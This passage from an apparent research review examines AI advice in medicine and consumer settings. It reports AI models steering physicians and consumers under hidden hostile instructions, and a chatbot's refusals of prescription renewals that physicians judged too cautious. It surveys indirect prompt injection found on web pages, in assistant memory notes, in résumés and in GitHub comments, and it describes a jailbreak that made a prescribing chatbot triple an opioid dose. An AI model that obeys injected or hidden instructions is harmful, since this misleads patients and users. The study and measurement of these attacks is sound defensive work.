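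Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only seven of them supplied more later. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were right, barely better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of the brain bleed in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

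The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it contained a single match, which favours a model that lists many possibilities over a person who names one or two. The comparison between people with and without a chatbot is fairer. But none of the participants was ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or panic.

### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

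Bean and colleagues tested the same models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually exceeded the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while participants' success rate was below 20%. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, whereas a patient has to work out which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study that the paper cites, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

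Simulated patients were not a good substitute for people either. When language models played the participants, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices of care were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results predicted real participants' choices of care only weakly and had no relationship to how often real participants named a relevant condition. A developer could not have used them to find the scenarios that confuse people. The same doubt applies to tests that simulate users in a mental-health crisis.

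The three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human participants. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies when researchers tested it without human participants, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. A newer model that asks better questions might draw out details that patients omit, but it would still have to make clear which of its suggestions is best.

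### A chatbot before the appointment

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied more than 10,000 outpatient visits in a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in China. They randomly chose which patients could use a chatbot before seeing the doctor. The chatbot attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

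These leanings carried over into consultations. Among patients without access to the chatbot, 87% received a prescription and 23% had a test. Access lowered the prescription rate by 4.6 percentage points and raised the testing rate by 2.7. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot. If it affected nobody else, it lowered prescribing among its users by 27 percentage points and raised testing by 16. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and were largely absent among those who emphasised their own authority.

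Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of lawsuits. OpenAI's guidelines at the time did include protecting the company from legal harm, but recommending a test over a drug also makes medical sense when a chatbot cannot examine the patient. The experiment measured only the effect of the advice, so it cannot show why the chatbot was cautious. It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, and patients with access were no more likely to return within two weeks, but some may have gone without a drug they needed. In surveys, patients with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though these estimates are imprecise.

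The study involved no attacker, and each piece of advice may have been defensible. It is still relevant to attacks because it shows that a consistent bias in a chatbot can change treatment even when patients see a doctor afterwards. The drug advertisements in Omar and colleagues' study created such a bias in models, but that study had no patients.

### Physicians with a hostile model

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 neurocritical care physicians from 42 countries made a series of decisions about anonymised patients in their field, the intensive care of people with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were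 correct and which were harmful.

| Result | Model told to help | Model told to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

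The attacker in this experiment controls the model's instructions, as in Yang and colleagues' test of hostile system prompts. The 49% figure therefore does not apply to an attacker who can only plant a false guideline in a hospital's library. Poisoned training might give a model a similar aim, but the figure would apply only if the model pursued that aim as skilfully as one with explicit instructions.

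The comparison also lacks a neutral group. The helpful model had instructions to promote the right answers, so the 47-percentage-point difference combines the harm from one model with any benefit from the other. Physicians working without a model might have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time.

Ordinary consumers are also easy to steer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a friend. Additional manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect. In the financial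 decisions, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two misleading ones.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that people may trust a model more on financial questions because its advice seems objective. But the financial decisions in the study were hypothetical purchases, such as a fitness tracker, so they are weak evidence about how people would respond to bad advice on their savings.

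### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Hidden instructions had far less effect in a political experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and paid 3,160 people to use it regularly. After four weeks of ordinary use, they instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, in one randomly chosen group. The chatbot was to do this only when the subject fitted the conversation, and at most once per conversation.

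Using the altered chatbot for eight weeks moved participants' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. When Velez and colleagues turned one of their survey questions into a hypothetical vote, the shift was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. Another group of participants used the unaltered chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points in the hypothetical vote.

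The covert argument was less effective partly because the chatbot rarely made it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the users never encountered it, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the service. They estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on users who did receive the argument. Rare delivery therefore roughly halved the effect across the whole group, but the open conversation was still five times as effective as the covert argument was on users who received it.

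The argument was also shorter in the covert conversations, where sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect of the covert conversations may also have faded, because Velez and colleagues often measured it days or weeks later, whereas they measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. The estimated effect on users who received the argument was larger, at 0.14 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the final 24 hours. That comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not choose these people at random.

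Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to persuade people both effectively and covertly by changing a chatbot's instructions alone. Yet Barrit and colleagues did this with physicians, most of whom noticed nothing. The most likely reason for the difference is that the physicians were asking for advice on the decisions the attacker had targeted, while the political chatbot had to wait for an opening and then challenge a view the user already held. Barrit and colleagues also measured decisions made with the model's help, whereas Velez and colleagues measured a general opinion at the end of eight weeks.

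Medical and financial advice is closer to the physicians' situation. A patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen has raised the subject herself, probably has no firm opinion and may act on the answer the same day. The small political effect therefore offers little reassurance about a medical chatbot with hostile instructions. It is more relevant to a general assistant whose operator wants to promote something that users seldom mention.

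Even users of the restrained version rated the service as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it. Participants in the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them but still changed their minds more, so recognising persuasion does not necessarily protect people from it.

### Physicians and ordinary mistakes

A reviewer will meet ordinary mistakes more often than sabotage. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how 228 US critical-care physicians handled imperfect AI advice about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI system, which was not a language model, compared a patient with similar past patients, estimated the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure,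 and recommended the combination with the lowest risk. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations seemed better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in complex cases.

The physicians therefore received only complex cases, with one of three kinds of advice. The table shows how often they chose a treatment that an expert panel rated optimal.

| Advice | Physicians' decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
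|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received one recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone. When the recommendation was poor, they often changed it slightly, for example by giving more fluid, and these adjusted plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans that departed from it completely. Seeing a recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose exactly that treatment, whether it was good or bad, which shows some unwarranted trust.

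The physicians' judgement prevented most of the harm that bad advice could have caused, but no kind of advice produced a statistically clear improvement over working without the system. Lists of options, which were meant to encourage independent thinking, worked no better than a single recommendation.

Doctors seem to have more trouble with errors in a language model's fluent explanations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI could consult GPT-4o about six invented cases. Physicians who saw suggestions into which researchers had inserted serious errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who saw suggestions without errors. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations also made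 the diagnoses of 111 medical students less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them.

Physicians found the sepsis system easier to overrule, perhaps because it gave no reasons for its advice. A conversational model can give reasons for a mistake and answer objections to it. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, since the sepsis physicians were specialists and the system's errors were not designed to deceive.

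### Trials in which assistance helped

The best evidence of benefit in routine care comes from Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The tool checked the officers' notes during each visit and alerted them to possible mistakes. It used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

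The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. In a sample of 2,000 visits, expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. The researchers found no safety problem caused by the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinic network, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

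Patients' health did not measurably improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result is compatible with effects from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Failures were so rare that a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. A trial in such a setting would need more than 100,000 patients to detect such a benefit, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

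Better notes may also make care look better than it is. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 at two clinics in Nigeria, where a physician examined and treated the same patients as the health workers. Academic physicians who read only the notes gave higher ratings to plans written with GPT-4's help, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. A model can make a plan fit the notes better, but it cannot account for a symptom that the health worker overlooked.

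Some simpler uses have produced clearer gains. Chen and colleagues cite one trial in which a chatbot that helped nurses at a hospital's reception increased patient satisfaction, and another in which a chatbot shortened specialist consultations by taking patients' histories beforehand. The history-taking chatbot performs the step that Bean and colleagues' participants had to manage alone, though shorter consultations do not show that diagnoses improved.

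### What human review can and cannot catch

A reviewer needs something to compare the model's advice with. The sepsis physicians could check recommendations against the patient's condition and their own knowledge, and they corrected many bad ones. A patient at home often has nothing comparable to check against. Even specialists have difficulty when the model that makes the mistake is also their main source of guidance on the case, as Barrit and colleagues' experiment shows, and omissions are even harder to notice.

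Individual reviewers would also struggle to notice a bias spread over many patients. At the Chinese hospital, a doctor might have found every recommended test reasonable. Chen and colleagues found the overall shift only by comparing thousands of visits with and without the chatbot. A hospital would need similar statistics to detect a model that slightly favoured one drug.

Having clinicians make their own plan before they see the model's may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. The Nigerian health workers did this, yet they were only slightly more likely to follow advice that matched the on-site physician's decisions than advice that did not. Clinicians' satisfaction is not a reliable check either. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), a study of five physicians, found no relation between how satisfied they were with an answer and how accurate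 or relevant its citations were.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the Kenyan tool's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed only 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and the experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Because so few alerts were unsound, most of these decisions must have concerned sound ones. Legal pressure may push doctors towards accepting a model's advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule a model could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

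Emanuel and colleagues argue in *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than AI under a physician's control, according to epocrates. Even if that is true on average, relying on AI alone could be dangerous in the cases a model handles badly. Without the physicians' corrections, the share of optimal sepsis decisions would have fallen from 56% to 32%. Even with the hostile model, physicians avoided the harmful option in about half of the targeted decisions.

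Human review is therefore worth having, but its value depends on the task, the reviewer and the kind of error. A hospital could measure this value by planting known errors in simulated cases, as the trial with 44 physicians did, and recording how many its own staff catch. Some cases should contain correct advice, because a reviewer who rejects everything would also catch every error.

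## Attacks found on the open web and in live traffic

Experiments with planted errors show what an attacker could do, but not how many people try. In 2026 several teams published the results of searches for real attacks, mainly indirect prompt injections, which leave text that software can find. They found many more pranks, promotions and warnings to data collectors than attempts at theft or sabotage. Nearly all their figures count attempts. An attempt succeeds only if a model reads the text and obeys it, and does harm only if a person or program then acts on the output.

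### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The team compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and software found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials or news articles that quoted such phrases, so two reviewers grouped similar cases and checked them by hand. They confirmed 12,075 instructions aimed at models, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

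Site operators had planted 80.6% of these instructions themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied for publication, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Instructions in user posts, which come closest to Wang and Saxena's threat model, appeared on 127 pages, or about one in nine million. However, the archive contains little social media, where a trading agent would be most likely to read strangers' posts.

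To study the purposes of the instructions, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The combined total of 15,387 does not measure prevalence, because the team retrieved only servers that matched the phrases it searched for. Some instructions in the table have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
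|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by asking for meaningless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors, for example by asking for a telltale phrase | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

It is doubtful that many of these disruption cases are offensive, as Khodayari and colleagues class them. The most common instruction is a request for random numbers, and at least one site owner combined it with a notice against training models on the site's content. Someone who tries to spoil the data of a program that copies pages in bulk may only be defending a website. The 13 attempts to extract secrets and the 157 instructions containing commands such as deleting files or databases are closer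 to what security researchers fear.

The team also reports that 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's existing task, but this is partly because many of the phrases it searched for were overrides. Among the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then, which suggests that the instructions last a long time. This evidence is also skewed by the search method, because a search at a single moment is more likely to catch long-lived instructions than brief ones. When the team reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone.

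Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They could have missed instructions in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording, and the archive lacks most pages that require a login. A site can also show an instruction only to AI visitors and send the archive a harmless page.

### How often the planted instructions worked

Khodayari and colleagues then chose 100 differently worded instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

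| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

HTML can show that a passage is invisible to human visitors. Plain text lacks that clue, so the instruction looks like part of the article. Khodayari and colleagues warn that the rates for the two longest forms are low partly because some models failed when the input was too long. Excluding those failures raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for the full response, so the failures explain little of the difference. The correction is imperfect because the smallest models, which were the easiest to fool, also failed most often.

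The three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and LFM2 2.6B) followed the malicious instructions in 8% of plain-text runs. GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini together followed them in five of 800 runs across all four forms. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates do not predict how often an agent would go wrong on the web. The test gave each wording equal weight, whether it was found on one page or thousands. It also used only a summarising task, with no tools. About half of the instructions in the combined collection were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. A model given only the page's text would not receive them.

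Most of the instructions were also fixed strings not adapted to any particular system, so their low success rate is weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker who knows it.

### Google's scan for malicious cases

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl for prompt injections and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It first used software to find known phrases, then used Gemini to assess whether the text belonged naturally in the document, and finally had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection. Real instructions to a model can also be benign. For example, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its article on these attacks with a note telling AI agents not to follow its examples.

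Most of the injections that Google confirmed were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business or to keep AI agents away. One page was designed to lure agents to another page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, including one that was evidently a website author's experiment. It also found several sites with commands to delete a user's files, but thought these commands were unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

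Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so they could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer than 200 attempts at theft or destructive commands in their combined collection. If Google's malicious category was about as small, the rise would be a few dozen cases. The monthly editions also vary between 2 and 3 billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for their size.

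The scan ended in February, left out most social media, which Google plans to study separately, and could miss attacks with uncommon wording. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The finding shows that someone is trying to profit from agents that can spend money, but not how often the attempts succeed.

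### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Some websites offer a button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prewritten request to summarise the page. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were adding an instruction to remember them as a trusted source. The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminal groups. One health service wanted assistants to remember it as a source of expertise, and a financial blog wanted to be their preferred source on cryptocurrency and finance. The most aggressive prompts told assistants to remember whole passages of marketing copy.

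The technique exploits the order of authority described in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. The button puts the company's text into the user's message, so the model has good reason to treat it as the user's request. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages would therefore not help. The method needs only a click, whereas the attacker in Lee and colleagues' study needed malicious software to alter a patient's message. However, an attentive user could notice the added text.

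The effect of that click lasts because the assistant's software saves short notes about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that the model receives these notes as trusted context, so a planted note can influence every request that retrieves it as long as the note exists.

Suppose a patient on warfarin clicks such a button on a supplement seller's website, and three months later asks her assistant what she can take for a sore knee. If the assistant recalls the note, it may rely on the seller's claims, even though nothing in her question is suspicious. Now suppose 1,000 people click and a tenth of their assistants store the note. If the note affected only one answer per assistant, the total would be 100. If each of those 100 people later asks 20 related questions, it could affect 2,000 answers.

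An attack may not require a click. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint has described how hidden text on a web page can become a stored "fact" that an agent uses in unrelated tasks weeks later.

Microsoft counted prompts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether any recommendation changed. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurs in its own Copilot. In experiments, drug advertisements and ownership interests placed in a model's input have biased its recommendations, so a stored note could plausibly do the same. Microsoft reviewed links in emails, so its count of 50 prompts leaves out buttons that people find while browsing and notes planted through private documents.

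### Where attackers know that a model is reading

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports a search of 196,682 real résumés, of which 2,030 (1%) appeared to contain hidden instructions. That is more than a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. Job applicants can be fairly sure that software will screen their résumés, while the author of a web page can only guess which models will read it. The two searches used different methods, but a gap this large suggests that people attack more often when they know a model is reading and have something to gain.

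About 280 of the 2,030 résumés the detector flagged may be false alarms, because only 86% of those it flagged in validation were real cases. The researchers call their figure a conservative lower bound, but that is true only if the detector missed more cases than it wrongly flagged.

Khodayari and colleagues found only 48 instructions promoting a job candidate, but web scans cannot reach private documents. None of the teams discussed here searched referral letters, insurance claims or loan applications, whose writers may have similar motives.

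False content is even harder to count than hidden instructions. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), the résumé researchers also found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many systems extract facts from a résumé before scoring it. Invented qualifications are a form of information injection, which the searches by Khodayari and colleagues and by Google would miss. The same searches would also miss forged drug guidelines and false reports of an executive's arrest, even if these were common.

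Coding agents are also targets. On GitHub, a platform for sharing code, anyone with an account can report a problem to a public project, and the project's AI agent may read the report. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) first tried a keyword search, but 116 of its 123 matches were false alarms. They then searched, regardless of wording, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. Among 142.7 million problem reports, proposed code changes and comments, they confirmed 2,281 hidden texts directed at AI.

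Only 43 of the hidden texts were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items. Two-thirds of the hidden texts were notes that projects had left to coordinate their own agents, and the rest restricted agents or told them how to write. The rate of hidden texts in new reports and code changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, but coordination notes grew fivefold. The overall increase is therefore not evidence that attacks are becoming more common.

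The few attacks were more carefully aimed than most of those on the web. More than half targeted a project's own agents, and one in five named an agent's actual tools or output fields, which shows that the attacker had studied the project. An attack in July tried to make an agent on a Google project expose an access credential. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None worked after software removed the hidden comments. The search of reports and comments did not cover instructions in visible text, so the count leaves those attacks out.

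### Few recorded incidents

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a ranking of the main security risks of language-model applications. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that security practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Misinformation, which includes a model's ordinary errors, was among the leading risks by number of incidents.

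OWASP says few successful attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop prompt injection. That may be true, but the record would look the same if serious attacks were rare or if victims seldom noticed them. Companies that run assistants could help settle the question by publishing how many attempts they block and how many they discover only afterwards.

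## Incidents, case reports and lawsuits

A well-documented case can connect a model's output to a particular injury or payment, which no experiment or web search described so far has done. In some cases an attacker or security tester tried to make the model fail, while in others someone asked an ordinary question and acted on the answer. Cases of the second kind are more informative about daily use, but it is often harder to establish what the model wrote and whether it caused the harm.

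### A tripled opioid dose in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that lets patients with chronic conditions renew prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York start-up. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

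The same month, Mindgard, a London security company, tested Doctronic's public chatbot with only the access any user has. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* describes how the testers got the chatbot to reveal part of its system prompt and then gave it false regulatory announcements. The chatbot tripled the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. It also classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and stated that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*. The attack combined prompt injection with information injection, as Lee and colleagues' experiments did. Mindgard says it reported the flaws on 23 and 27 January, and that Doctronic's support system closed the ticket within two days both times.

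Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that the renewal system in Utah is built differently. It takes the drug from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks the dose against an outside database. It covers about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilot, also said Mindgard's findings do not reflect the system that handles prescriptions. Mindgard's founder told MedCity News his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

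If Pavelle's description is accurate, the tripled dose could never have become a prescription, because the limits are in ordinary software that the model cannot change. Wang and Saxena found no such limits in the code of published trading agents. Everyone in this dispute has an interest in the outcome. Mindgard sells security tools, Doctronic sells the chatbot, and the state approved the pilot. Only an outside test of the renewal system itself could settle whether Pavelle's description is accurate.

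Mindgard's test proves that a user could corrupt the medical advice of a public product. The corruption lasted for one session and did not affect other users. The main remaining danger is that a manipulated conversation could distort the medical summary that a physician reads later. Pavelle responds that a licensed physician reviews every prescription, but that protection is weaker if the physician relies on the summary.

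Mindgard also tested Heidi, a program that drafts doctors' notes. Heidi's head of security answered that users would have to manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the result, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*. This is a reasonable reply to a test in which the attacker and the only possible victim are the same person, but it would not cover instructions someone else had hidden in a document Heidi reads.

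### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. The letter did not mention Mindgard. The members objected that every renewal requires a clinician to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works, without which patients might stay on the wrong drug for months or years. They also complained that the state had told them about the pilot only after it went live.

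The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was in its first phase, in which a licensed physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Early news coverage had often described the system as autonomous, which was not yet true.

Two weeks later, a memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) partly supported the board's argument. The pilot did not require access to a patient's full medical record, so a renewal could be based on pharmacy dispensing records. These lack laboratory results and hospital notes, and may still show a drug as active when a doctor stopped it at the last visit. The office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. It also argued that many conventional renewals rely on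 equally little information, and that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records.

Some of the remaining drugs carry the same danger as the warfarin in the clinic example. The list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which should rule out warfarin, but it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which also slow clotting. The office proposed that the system ask about black stools, other signs of bleeding and recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen before each renewal of these drugs, and send the patient to a physician if any answer is positive. It also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, records that one drug has come off the list but does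 not name it.

All of these failures can happen without an attacker. For example, a patient could answer every question honestly and still receive a drug her doctor had meant to stop.

### How the pilot stands

The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed that request. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

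The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an approval but never the reverse. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. More importantly, they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician might not know about it either and would then agree with the AI. High agreement therefore cannot rule out the failure that the medical board fears most.

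Excessive caution was a more common error. Physicians considered 31% of the system's refusals to renew too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, but the adjusted version would need a new safety check because it might also approve more unsafe ones.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. When the system and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

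The plans for the second phase are less clear. The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board that a clinician would have to review renewals soon after the system issued them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a sample of 10%, which would leave the other 90% without physician review. The American College of Physicians has expressed concern about any proposal to let an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

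Doctronic's agreement with Utah runs for 12 months from signing, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* dates the signing to October 2025, so the pilot would have needed an extension to continue past October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's pilots on 9 October. By then Utah had also authorised Nolla Health to let AI issue first prescriptions, starting with acne (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026).

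### Poisoning by a salt substitute

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and tried to leave, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

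The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He told the doctors that, after consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, and its toxic effects were well known a century ago.

The blood test confirmed the poisoning, but the evidence for the chatbot's role is the patient's account. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long outdated by December 2026. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

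That test makes the patient's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer may have been correct for that use but dangerous for his. He may also have left his purpose out of the question or overlooked a warning. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often made similar mistakes. The case shows how an ordinary question could lead to a severe injury, but preventing another would require knowing which step failed, and only the missing conversation could show that.

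### A refund that the airline did not offer

The Air Canada case is less serious but much better documented. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline said it did not give such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

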